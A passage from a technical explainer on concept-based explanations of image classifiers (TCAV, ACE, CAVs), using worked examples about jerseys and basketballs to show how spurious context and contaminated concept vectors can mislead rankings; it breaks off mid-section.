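Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD and ACE in a study with 41 participants. Each participant saw a photograph with one region highlighted and had to match the region to one of five concepts from the same class. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD and 43% with ACE, while guessing would give about 20%. ACE's score was much lower than the 99% in the original study, but telling apart five parts of the same kind of object is harder than picking out an image that doesn't belong.

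HU-MCD's developers also repeated the tests of adding and removing concepts, this time measuring accuracy against the share of the picture that was visible, to account for the size of the concepts. When they added concepts to a hidden picture in ACE's order, accuracy was close to that of a random order. HU-MCD did better in both tests. Although its developers ran the comparison themselves, on only ten classes, the result makes it harder to rely on the exact order of an ACE ranking.

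Contextual concepts still appeared with better segmentation. For "tailed frog", HU-MCD's fourth concept was human hands, presumably because people often hold these small animals up for the camera. Grobrügge and colleagues regard this as a sign of a spurious correlation in the photographs. HU-MCD finds such concepts even though it uses more accurate outlines and a different measure of importance, so a preference for large, easily separated areas can't be the only reason ACE finds them.

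*CRAFT*, another method for finding concepts, also replaces the TCAV score. It uses Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the variation in a network's output comes from each concept when the strengths of all the concepts vary at random. One of its examples of possible bias again involved an item of clothing, ski pants, in a case where a network mistook an astronaut for a shovel.

Such concepts seem to follow the training photographs closely. Huang and colleagues found that city streets had a positive influence on several classes of vehicle, but not on "jeep". When they looked through the jeep photographs, they saw many taken in deserts and woodland, and none in a city.

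## Why would a classifier give more weight to the context than to the object?

If the ranking for "basketball" is right and Inception-V3 does give jerseys more weight than the ball, training may still have worked as intended. Training adjusts a network to give the correct label a higher probability, and any property that separates one class from the others helps with that, whether or not it belongs to the object.

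### One label for the whole picture

The label "basketball" applies to a whole photograph, so it doesn't show the network that the word means the ball rather than the player, the hoop or the floor. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) explains that the builders of ImageNet searched the web for pictures of each class and then had online workers confirm that each picture contained the object. A photograph of a crowded match with a ball at its edge would have met that requirement.

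Each picture also has only one label, even if it shows several things with their own classes. Stock and Cisse asked online workers to look at pictures that ResNet-101, a common deep network, had labelled wrongly, and say whether the network's label was relevant. For 40% of these pictures, all five workers said yes. The class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* includes "jersey", "scoreboard", "knee pad" and "running shoe", all of which could appear in a photograph of a basketball match. If the label is "basketball", training raises the probability of that class at the expense of the other four, even if the jerseys fill far more of the picture than the ball.

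The list has only three classes for people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. Basketball players have no class of their own, so photographs of them are likely to end up under "basketball". The network may then learn something closer to "people playing basketball" than to the ball itself.

### A worked example

Imagine a classifier that detects only two things, a jersey and a ball, and has to decide whether a picture belongs to "basketball". One picture in 1,000 does, which is roughly the proportion in a collection with 1,000 classes. The detection rates are:

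| | Basketball pictures | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Jersey detected | 96% | 1% |
| Ball detected | 70% | 2% |

The 96% comes from the 48 jerseys that Ghorbani and colleagues found in 50 photographs. All the other numbers are invented. The ball's rate is lower than the jersey's because the ball is often small or partly hidden behind a hand, and its rate in other pictures is 2% because oranges and other balls can look similar. The example assumes that the two features are independent within each group, so that seeing a jersey in a basketball picture doesn't change the chance of seeing a ball.

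Under these assumptions, the best possible classifier adds a fixed weight for each feature it detects:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the share of basketball pictures with the feature, q is the share of other pictures with it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The jersey gets a weight of 3.18 + 4.60, or about 7.8, and the ball gets 0.85 + 3.89, or about 4.7.

The classifier adds these weights to a starting value of −11.3, which is low because the class is rare and because a picture with neither feature is unlikely to show basketball. The total is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "basketball" divided by the probability of "not basketball". Converted back into probabilities, the four possible results are:

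| Detected | Probability of "basketball" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00001 |
| Ball only | 0.0014 |
| Jersey only | 0.029 |
| Both | 0.77 |

A picture with a jersey but no ball gets about 20 times the probability of one with a ball but no jersey, although neither object is enough for the label. The ball has less weight mainly because the classifier misses it in 30% of basketball pictures. Failing to detect a ball therefore divides the odds by only about 3, while failing to detect a jersey divides them by about 25. Even if the classifier detected a ball in 0.1% of other pictures instead of 2%, the ball's weight would rise only to 7.75, just below the jersey's 7.77.

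The 96% comes from a sample of 50 photographs, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. The jersey's weight would then be 6.4, which still puts it first. The order is more sensitive to how common jerseys are in other pictures. If about 17% of those pictures contain jerseys, the two weights are equal, and above that the ball's weight is larger.

A real network has thousands of features, and many of them overlap. Jerseys, hoops and wooden floors tend to appear together, so they would share some of the weight that the example gives to jerseys alone.

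### Other classes with jerseys

The class list gives some idea of how common jerseys might be in the other classes. If every picture in ten of those classes showed a jersey and no other picture did, the rate would be about 1%. There are enough candidates for that, including "jersey" itself (which also covers T-shirts), "ballplayer", "baseball", "volleyball", "soccer ball", "rugby ball" and "football helmet". Reaching 17% would take more than 170 such classes, which seems unlikely in a list that includes over 100 breeds of dog.

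However, this average covers both dogs and volleyball, and only volleyball is easy to confuse with basketball. Suppose that jerseys appear in 80% of volleyball pictures and that the classifier detects a basketball in 2% of them (both numbers are again invented). The jersey's weight for telling basketball from volleyball is then only 1.8, while the ball's is still 4.7. A classifier could therefore depend mostly on jerseys to separate basketball from dogs and teapots, but mostly on the ball to separate it from volleyball.

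TCAV uses the logit of a single class, so it doesn't make this distinction. If a jersey raises the logits for "basketball" and "volleyball" together, it can get a high TCAV score for both, even though equal increases don't change which of the two classes has the higher logit.

Co-occurrence can also explain why a network treats some people as more typical of a class than others. Stock and Cisse looked for this in the class "basketball". They altered the pixels of correctly labelled pictures in small steps designed to make the network change its answer. Pictures that kept their label after ten steps counted as "prototypes", meaning typical examples in the eyes of the network. Pictures that lost it after one step counted as "criticisms", or poor fits. Stock and Cisse then inspected some of each:

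| | At least one black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| All training pictures of the class | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

The training pictures were almost evenly balanced, but the prototypes and criticisms were not. Stock and Cisse also collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet whose main visible difference was the players' skin colour. ResNet-101 labelled every picture containing a black person "basketball" and gave the others different labels. The paired photographs must have differed in other ways too, but the results are consistent with the counts.

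Stock and Cisse suggest that black people may be more common in the basketball class than in the others. Under the formula from the worked example, this could give black people more weight than white people even in a balanced class. If black people appeared in 5% of other pictures and white people in 25% (invented figures), the weights would be 3.1 for black people and 1.3 for white people. Stock and Cisse left the hypothesis for later studies to test. *Auditing ImageNet* (2019) repeats it and proposes a way to annotate the demographic attributes of people in large image collections. Researchers would need such annotations for basketball and the other classes to confirm the hypothesis.

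Stock and Cisse ranked patches of a basketball photograph by how much each contributed to the label. The writing on the jersey and the player's skin ranked above the ball. This agrees with the ranking by Ghorbani and colleagues, although the network and the method were different. However, this was only one photograph, and the writing, the cloth and the skin were next to each other.

### Small objects

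Most ImageNet objects are large. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) reports that boxes drawn around them cover about half of the picture on average. Balls in sports photographs are often an exception. Of all 1,000 classes, "volleyball" had the objects furthest from the centre on average.

Fatima and colleagues used software to paint over the object in each validation picture with a plausible background, and had the network ConvNeXt-Base label what was left. It still recognised some classes particularly well, including basketball, volleyball, snorkel, bobsled and canoe. So this network, at least, often seems able to identify a basketball photograph from everything but the ball. The test is imperfect because the software could only remove objects with a box around them, so a second ball without a box would have stayed in the picture.

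Across all the classes, networks tended to do better without the object when it was small and off-centre, but Fatima and colleagues describe the correlation as weak. Part of the correlation may be a side effect of the test, since painting over a small object leaves more of the picture intact.

A second experiment controlled for this by pasting objects into pictures at fixed sizes. When the object filled a quarter of the picture, a ResNet-50 lost about 17 percentage points of accuracy if the object was pasted onto a background from another picture instead of its own. When the object filled only a sixteenth, the network lost about 34 points, and its accuracy fell to 12%. The network therefore depended much more on the background when the object was small.

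In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) selected 15 ImageNet classes with very strong spurious cues and found a similar pattern. The objects in these classes were less centred and took up much less space than those in a comparison set, and networks relied more on spurious features to recognise them.

The context can be a neighbouring feature rather than scenery. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) added a small amount of noise to particular features in photographs and measured how much accuracy a ResNet-50 lost. Accuracy fell by 42 percentage points when the noise was on the fingers in pictures of "band aid", and by 46 when it was on the other keys in pictures of "space bar". In both cases, the neighbouring feature is usually larger than the object and almost always present, much like a jersey in a basketball picture.

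### Features that are easy to learn

The worked example assumes that the classifier finds the best possible weights. Real networks may not, because training can favour a feature that is easy to learn over one that predicts the label better. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They made artificial data with two features, one more predictive and the other more available, and trained networks on it. They then queried each network on 900 combinations of the two features to see which one its answers followed. Some reliance on the less predictive feature can be correct, since it may still carry useful information, so Hermann and colleagues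 subtracted the reliance of a statistically optimal classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive. Linear models had little of this bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it, and deeper networks were more biased.

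Hermann and colleagues then repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours indicated the class, and varied availability by changing the sizes of the shapes. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, and at a size ratio of four to one it did so even when the smaller shape's colour was the better guide to the class. So besides missing a small ball more often, a network may also give it too little weight when it does detect it.

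One reason may be that the network learns less from a picture once it can label it from the context. Training usually minimises the loss −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss falls at a rate of 1 − p as the correct label's logit rises, and that factor scales every weight update for the picture. Before the network has learned anything, p is about 0.001, so the factor is close to 1. If the jersey alone raises p to 0.9, the factor drops to 0.1, and any update that would teach the network to use the ball in that picture is only about a tenth as large as it would have been at the start.

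*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes this kind of starvation in networks that classify textures. The networks often learned from a few low-frequency components, which are the broad changes in brightness and colour across a picture. The many high-frequency components, which are the fine detail, predicted the label better, but the low frequencies came to dominate the training once a network had started to learn from them.

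It is less clear how strong the effect can be. In 2020, Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that the trained networks depended entirely on the digits, and replacing the photographs made no difference. Larger networks and several special training methods didn't change this. But the 2026 work also reports that the strongest components of what networks learn do generally respond to the photographs. The easier feature, here the digit, may therefore decide the answer even when the network has also learned the other.

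The amount of training data also affects which feature a network relies on. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compressing the labels into as few bits as possible. The total is the length of a rule plus the length of the corrections for cases where the rule is wrong. Suppose a jersey rule takes 200 bits and a ball rule takes 2,000, but the ball rule saves 0.1 bits of corrections per picture (all invented numbers). The ball rule gives a shorter total only after 18,000 pictures. In a partly artificial test, Kasetty and colleagues found that as the training set grew, networks moved from one feature to another in the order this theory predicts. More data helps when the misleading feature is simple, but a smaller training set can keep a network from learning a misleading feature that is complex.

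Predictivity and availability are also harder to separate in practice than in an artificial dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label increased. If that holds for photographs of basketball, jerseys would be more available both because they are large and because they appear in nearly all of the photographs.

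None of these experiments involved jerseys and balls, so it is plausible but not certain that a classifier would start learning jerseys before balls. Simplicity bias can also help. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites earlier work in which a stronger preference for simple functions improved performance on image tasks.

### When the weights cause errors

Using the jersey makes the classifier in the worked example much better, as long as new pictures resemble the training pictures. Out of 100,000 pictures, 100 show basketball. A classifier that accepted every picture with a ball would find 70 of them but also accept 1,998 others. The classifier that uses both features accepts a picture only if it detects a ball and a jersey, since no other combination gets a probability above one half. It finds 67 of the 100 and wrongly accepts about 20. Anyone who tested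 the two classifiers on pictures from the same source would choose the one that uses jerseys.

The classifier makes more mistakes when jerseys become a less reliable sign of basketball. In photographs from playgrounds, perhaps only 20% of basketball pictures would show a jersey, and the same classifier would then find 14 out of 100 instead of 67. In a sports archive where 60% of the non-basketball pictures show jerseys, it would wrongly accept 1.2% of them instead of 0.02%. Both calculations keep the classifier's weights, the meaning of "basketball" and all the other invented rates the same.

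Some errors occur even when the test pictures resemble the training pictures. The classifier rejects every basketball picture without a jersey, but this hardly affects its average accuracy because there are only 4 such pictures in 100. Stock and Cisse's findings are more troubling, because the pictures that were less typical of the class as the network had learned it mostly showed white players. If such a network were used to sort photographs, it could make more mistakes on pictures of one group of people than another, and its overall accuracy would not reveal the difference.

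Real networks make the opposite error too, labelling a picture with an object that isn't there. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) includes web photographs that four ImageNet networks labelled "hummingbird" because of a bird feeder, or "freight car" because of graffiti. The researchers picked photographs that showed the spurious feature without the object, so we can't tell from these examples how common such errors are in everyday use. But features like these heavily influenced every network they tested that was trained only on the standard ImageNet collection, and they conclude that the problem lies mainly in the training set rather than in the classifier.

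An experiment by Fatima and colleagues supports this. They trained their ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of pictures for each combination of object size, position and background type, which made the background a much less reliable guide to the label. Accuracy rose from 12% to 55% for the smallest objects on unrelated backgrounds, and from 72% to 77% for large objects on their original backgrounds.

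## Does the concept vector stand for the concept it is named after?

Jerseys can rank first for "basketball" even if the classifier ignores them. This can happen if the jersey CAV points partly towards something the classifier does use, such as the ball. The classifier would then be working as intended, and the error would be in the vector.

### A jersey vector with a ball in it

Suppose a layer has only two activations, one for jerseys and one for balls, and the "basketball" logit equals the ball activation. The gradient is then (0, 1) in every picture, and jerseys don't affect the logit.

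An analyst who wants to test the jersey concept collects photographs of players from match reports. Every photograph also shows a ball, so each has activations of (4, 3). The random pictures show neither object and have activations of (0, 0). A support vector machine places its dividing line at right angles to the step from (0, 0) to (4, 3), because that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Dividing the step by its length, 5, gives a CAV of (0.8, 0.6).

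The sensitivity to this vector is 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 in every basketball picture, so jerseys get a TCAV score of 1 even though the sensitivity comes entirely from the ball.

The usual safeguards don't catch the mistake because the linear classifier separates the two batches perfectly and the concept passes the significance test. Much less contamination would have the same effect. For example, a vector of (0.99, 0.14) points almost exactly at jerseys and still scores 1.

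A correct ball CAV, (0, 1), would also score 1, so the two concepts would tie. The jersey ranks higher if the ball's vector is less reliable. For example, if the ball pictures are few and messy, the ball CAV might point slightly away from the ball activation in one run out of ten. The ball would score 0 in that run and 0.9 on average, so it would rank below the jersey, even though the jersey has no influence on the classifier.

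If the jersey pictures contained no balls, their activations would be (4, 0), the CAV would be (1, 0), and the sensitivity would be exactly 0. In practice, the CAV would tilt slightly towards the ball in some runs and slightly away from it in others, so the score would jump between 1 and 0. It would average about 0.5, which is correct for a concept with no effect.

The jersey ranking from 2019 is less exposed to this problem than the invented one, because ACE cuts the jerseys out of the photographs, so a ball elsewhere in a photograph can't affect the vector. But at ACE's coarsest setting, a piece covers about a fifteenth of the picture, which could be large enough to include both a jersey and a ball held against it. Even a perfect cut-out of a jersey usually includes a number, some lettering and perhaps an arm. The random photographs mostly lack these things, so any of them could help the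 linear classifier tell the two sets apart and so affect the vector.

### A horse vector trained without horses

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much real CAVs depend on things that merely accompany the concept by training vectors on examples that didn't show the concept. They used 148 kinds of object from the Broden collection, such as horses, cars and buildings, and a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

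For "horse", the first classifier was an ordinary linear one trained on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. It wrongly labelled some other pictures without horses as "horse", and 50 of these false positives served as the concept pictures for a second classifier, which was therefore trained without any pictures of horses. Both classifiers were then tested on the same new pictures, half of them with horses.

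Across all 148 concepts, the ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time and the ones trained on false positives 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier can therefore detect horses fairly well from things that often surround or resemble them, so good accuracy is weak evidence that a CAV stands for its concept.

The vectors themselves were also alike. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity, which for two vectors of length 1 is their dot product. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The ordinary vector and its false-positive counterpart, which was trained without examples of the concept, had an average similarity of 0.62. That is higher than the similarity between the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room (0.44), and between those for "countertop"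 and "toilet", the closest pair of different concepts listed (0.535).

Some of this resemblance was inevitable, since the first classifier chose the pictures that trained the second. Not all of those pictures were misleading, either. The false positives for "dog" seem to have shared the features of living animals, which are part of being a dog. Those for "building" shared sky, and those for "car" shared roads and buildings, which fits the worry about context much better. The 74% combines both kinds of case, so it doesn't measure how much of a typical vector consists of scenery.

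The cause is probably that a late layer has far more activations than the analyst has pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a linear classifier could sort the training pictures without error for all 148 concepts. Many different surfaces would separate the pictures equally well. The training procedure picks one for its geometry, and this criterion does not favor a surface that uses only the horse over one that uses the horse and the pasture.

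### Roads, vegetation and a corner of the sky

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to see what the vectors represented. They generated pictures whose activations align as closely as possible with a CAV, using the method with which earlier researchers had produced the dumbbell with an arm attached. The picture for "car" contained road and vegetation. When they sorted real photographs by similarity to the car vector, street scenes with roads, plants and buildings ranked highest.

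For a third view, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues split the linear classifier's weighted sum by position. Each activation contributes its value times its weight, and adding up the contributions at each place in the grid gives a map of where the decision comes from. The map for cars often highlighted the wheels and the road beneath them, while the map for buildings highlighted an upper corner of the picture. They suspect that the corner helps to tell whether a photograph was taken outdoors, although it is odd that the map doesn't highlight the whole sky. This may be because networks of this type handle the edges of a picture differently, which can reveal where in the picture something is.

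If a vector contains an unwanted direction, an analyst can subtract it:

cleaned vector = v − (v · u) u

Here v is the CAV and u is the unwanted direction, both of length 1. In the invented example, v is (0.8, 0.6) and u is the ball vector (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.6, so the result is (0.8, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the false-positive vector from the car vector, the generated picture showed much less road and vegetation. They call this a promising idea rather than a finished method, and note that it might work no better than adding the false positives to the training pictures as examples of "not a car".

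### Measuring alignment

Since accuracy can mislead, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose other measures of concept alignment. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on pictures whose background has been swapped for a random one, so a horse may stand in a kitchen. The segmentation score uses the position maps and gives the share of the positive contributions that fall on the object. Augmentation robustness measures how little a change that leaves the concept in place moves the activations along the CAV:

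robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

Δz is the change in the activations when someone flips the picture, turns it grey, adds noise or replaces its background, and ‖Δz‖ is its length. A value of 1 means the change is at right angles to the vector.

They compared ordinary classifier-CAVs with pattern-CAVs, which subtract one average from another, and segmentation-CAVs, which learn from outlines of the object. They also tried "pooled" versions that use the same weights at every position in the picture. The results below are averages over five repeats with 50 pictures on each side:

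| Type of CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Pattern | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |

The accuracy of ordinary classifier-CAVs falls from 83% to 55%, close to guessing, when the background changes. Segmentation-CAVs are the least accurate at finding the concept in normal pictures but the most accurate once the background no longer helps. They still get only about 60% of the altered pictures right, and none of the methods comes near full alignment.

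The drop in hard accuracy may be partly due to the network, because a new background can stop it from detecting the object. The ResNet-50 that Fatima and colleagues tested often failed to recognise small objects on unrelated backgrounds, and no CAV can recover information that the layer no longer holds. The segmentation score depends on the object's size, because contributions spread evenly over the picture would score 0.1 for an object that covers a tenth of it. Robustness is close to 1 for almost any vector, because two directions in a space with so many dimensions are usually close to a right angle. All three measures are better for comparing vectors for the same concept than for showing that one of them is sound.

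### The dog test

A vector with a lot of background in it may still affect the right classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues checked this with the concept "dog", which suits ImageNet because 117 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds. For each class, they counted how often a small step along the dog vector raised the probability of that class in pictures of dogs. The original TCAV score uses pictures of the class itself, so these results aren't quite TCAV scores in that sense.

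For the dog breeds, the step raised the probability about 70% of the time. For most other classes, the figure was near 50%, as it should be for a concept that doesn't matter. All the types of CAV showed this pattern. Some related classes, such as monkeys and apes, had smaller peaks, which suggests that the vectors also carried information about animals in general. These peaks shrank when the weights were the same at every position.

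This supports TCAV, since the dog vector mostly affected dogs despite its poor hard accuracy. But dog breeds are about the easiest case, and a share of 70% for classes made up entirely of dogs leaves little room for ranking concepts. If the effect of "dog" on "beagle" is no clearer than that, a gap of a few hundredths between a jersey and a ball doesn't mean much.

### When two concepts share a direction

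With real photographs, nobody knows for certain what the network uses, so it is hard to prove that a high score is wrong. Nicolson and colleagues therefore built Elements, a set of artificial pictures that each contain several simple shapes. They control which colours, shapes and textures occur together, and these determine the class labels.

The networks were trained on three versions of the pictures. When every combination of color and shape was equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the two vectors were slightly similar. When all red shapes were triangles and all triangles were red, they were almost as similar to each other as each was to itself.

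Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. Only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers in the version of the dataset with every combination, but red also scored high in the version where only triangles could be red. The probe pictures for "red" used combinations that occur in the dataset, so they presumably showed only triangles, much as the invented jersey pictures always show a ball.

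Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for red is misleading, because the network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle. But every red shape in this version is a triangle, so a network that took red as extra evidence for "triangle" would make no mistakes either. Testing the network on striped red squares would show whether it uses red, but the dataset contains none. The experiment convincingly shows that vectors merge when concepts occur together, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier ignores red.

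A concept's vector can also encode the absence of other concepts. Each shape in the Elements dataset has only one colour, and the CAV for "red" often pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". A high score for red may therefore partly mean that blue counts against the class.

### Different layers, different answers

An analyst has to choose a layer, and a vector from one layer can't simply be translated into a vector from another. Between layers, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with 0. Suppose a step along a CAV adds 2 to some activation before the ReLU. If the activation was 1, the output rises from 1 to 3. If it was −1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and if it was −3, the output stays at 0. The same step in the earlier layer has three different effects in the later one, so no single vector there can match it for every picture.

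Nicolson and colleagues prove more generally that two vectors in different layers can have the same effect for every picture only if the computation between the layers is a linear function, possibly with an added part that repeats exactly along the earlier vector. A trained network is unlikely to meet this condition. Even when they searched for the best matching vector in the later layer of a ResNet-50, some mismatch remained.

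TCAV scores for the same concept can therefore conflict between layers. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although linear classifiers could identify crosses at both with over 93% accuracy. The positive score makes little sense, since a cross is not a square. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes mattered for "tiger" and "leopard" near the end of the network but apparently not in the earlier layers tested, although classifiers could identify stripes with over 96% accuracy at all of these layers.

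To see how common this is, they computed an agreement score that is 1 if all the significant results for a concept and class fall on the same side of neutral, and 0 if they split evenly. The average for 16 concepts and 6 classes from ImageNet was 0.87. Only 2% of the combinations were evenly split, but 14% scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the others. So most results stay on the same side of neutral when the layer changes, but an analyst who checks only one layer can't tell which ones don't.

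Later layers are not always safer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues repeated the dog test at other layers and found several late ones where the dog breeds did not stand out clearly. They attributed this to poor alignment, because a concept usually becomes easier to separate towards the end of a network.

### Where the concept sits in the picture

In a layer whose activations form a grid, a CAV has separate weights for each position. If the jerseys in the concept pictures are always in the middle, the vector can represent "jersey in the middle".

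Nicolson and colleagues showed this by measuring the length of the vector's part at each position. When the concept pictures had stripes only in certain places, the vector was long there and close to zero elsewhere. Positions where it is near zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score, however much the network uses them. In Elements, they included classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, a vector for stripes on the left scored high, but a vector for stripes on the right often gave no significant result.

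This could lead TCAV to underrate a ball. Photographs from a search for "ball" are likely to show it large and central, but in a photograph of a match it may be anywhere. A vector computed from the search results would then put most of its weight on the centre and miss much of the effect of a ball near the edge. No one seems to have tested this for basketballs, but flipping or shifting the concept pictures before computing the CAV is a simple precaution.

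### Which pictures to use

The largest differences come from the choice of the probe set. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, computed CAVs for 32 concepts from two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal, using the same layer of the same network, a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The vectors separated their concepts well. Quality here is the AUC, the probability that the linear classifier gives a higher value to a picture with the concept than to one without it. Yet the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees:

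| Concept | AUC with ADE20k | AUC with Pascal | Similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.267 |
| Car | 96.9% | 90.3% | 0.147 |
| Grass | 95.1% | 91.7% | 0.040 |
| Sofa | 95.9% | 91.2% | −0.009 |
| Mean of all 32 | 92.0% | 88.1% | 0.087 |

"Ceiling" was the best match of all. The two sofa vectors have no more in common than two random directions would.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections show different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but 0.5% of ADE20k pictures, and bedrooms in Pascal tend to have a person or an animal on the bed. A different kind of concept-based explanation, which represents each class as a weighted sum of concepts, also changed with the collection. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and by plaything and road with Pascal.

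But two very different vectors can still have the same TCAV score. For example, in a layer with three activations and a gradient of (0, 0, 1), the vectors (0.95, 0, 0.3) and (0, 0.95, 0.3) have a similarity of about 0.09, close to the average in the table. Yet both have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a TCAV score of 1, because they differ only in activations that don't affect the logit. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors, not the scores, so their result gives strong reason to doubt what the vectors mean but weaker reason to doubt the rankings.

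They advise using probe pictures that resemble the network's training data. As a rough check, they retrained the network's final layer on each collection to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer did so for 75.7% of the pictures with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k seems the better match for this network. They don't discuss the drawback that pictures resembling the training data also share its coincidences. In photographs like those in ImageNet, jerseys appear with balls, hoops and arenas. An analyst may do better with pictures from a similar source, chosen so that the rival concepts are equally common in pictures with and without the concept being tested.

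A concept vector also depends on which pictures are used as examples without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested concepts that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. When the examples without the concept were random skin pictures, the linear classifiers were right only 50% to 65% of the time. Using pictures that doctors had labelled as free of the concept raised this to between 60% and 75%. But the vectors for regular and irregular vessels, which should be opposites, were then more similar to each other than to those for most other concepts.

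The probable reason is that both vectors came from a comparison with the same pictures, so both partly mean "has visible vessels". Nicolson and colleagues decided that they couldn't interpret the scores for these concepts. Yet the scores looked very reasonable, because many agreed across layers and irregular features counted towards cancer, as a doctor would expect. Anyone who judged the vectors by whether the results made sense would have accepted them.

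The random draw of pictures is a minor problem compared with this. Wenkmann and Garreau found that using more random pictures stabilizes the vector, and the same effect appears in a vision transformer, a newer design not based on the usual grid of filters. But the direction the vector settles on depends on the concept pictures. In the invented example, more random pictures would only make the analyst more certain of (0.8, 0.6).

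### Checks before believing a ranking

The easiest check is to count how often other objects appear in the concept pictures and in the random ones. If 80% of the jersey pictures show a ball and 2% of the random ones do, the jersey vector is likely to partly represent balls, however accurate its classifier is. The remedy is to add jerseys without balls, such as team portraits or clothes on hangers, to the jersey pictures and some balls without jerseys to the random ones. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifier-CAVs generally became better aligned with more training pictures, which give the classifier more counterexamples to learn from.

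The next step is to run the linear classifier on pictures that show one concept without the other, and to check its weighted sum as well as its label. In the invented example, the sum is 5 for a jersey with a ball and 0 for neither, with the dividing line halfway at 2.5. A jersey alone gets 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and counts as a jersey. A ball alone gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and doesn't. Both labels are correct, so measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal a problem. But a ball alone raises the sum from 0 to 1.8, which wouldn't happen with a sound jersey vector.

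Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing all the concept vectors and checking that their similarities make sense. Here, the jersey and ball vectors have a similarity of 0.6, which is a clear warning. They also advise computing the scores at several layers, except any layer followed only by a weighted sum. If a concept ranks first at one layer and last at another, the analyst should report that instead of picking the more plausible result.

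Computing the vector again from a second collection of pictures also helps. If the jersey and the ball change places in the ranking, the ranking depends on the pictures as well as on the classifier. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that the concept should be easy for a network to learn. In one of their tests, the explanation for "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to recognise than the bathroom. A network is unlikely to use a screen door to recognise a bathroom if it can barely detect the screen door.

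Finally, the analyst can subtract the jersey vector's component along the ball vector and recompute the score. This works in the invented example because the ball vector is clean. If the ball pictures had come from the same matches, the ball vector might have been (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the component along it from (0.8, 0.6) and scaling the result gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a sensitivity of −0.6 in every picture. The jersey's score would drop from 1 to 0, and a concept that the classifier ignores would seem to count strongly against "basketball". Using better pictures is therefore safer than subtraction, at least until the analyst has checked the ball vector as carefully as the jersey vector.

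## What do the directional variants of TCAV change?

Better pictures can improve a concept vector, but several researchers have instead changed the calculation. Some of these directional variants estimate the concept's direction differently, and others change how movement along it counts towards the score. They correct different errors, so whether a variant helps depends on which error put a concept at the top. None of them changes the classifier, so if Inception-V3 really relies on jerseys for "basketball", a more accurate variant should still rank them high.

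### Weights that cancel noise

An ordinary CAV uses the weights that best separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Those weights don't necessarily point in the direction the concept moves the activations.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and every picture's activations have the form

a = z(1, 0) + n(1, 1)

Here z is the strength of the jersey concept, and n is noise unrelated to jerseys, such as the brightness of the photograph. The two activations are z + n and n. Adding a jersey to the picture raises z but doesn't change n, so the concept's true direction is (1, 0).

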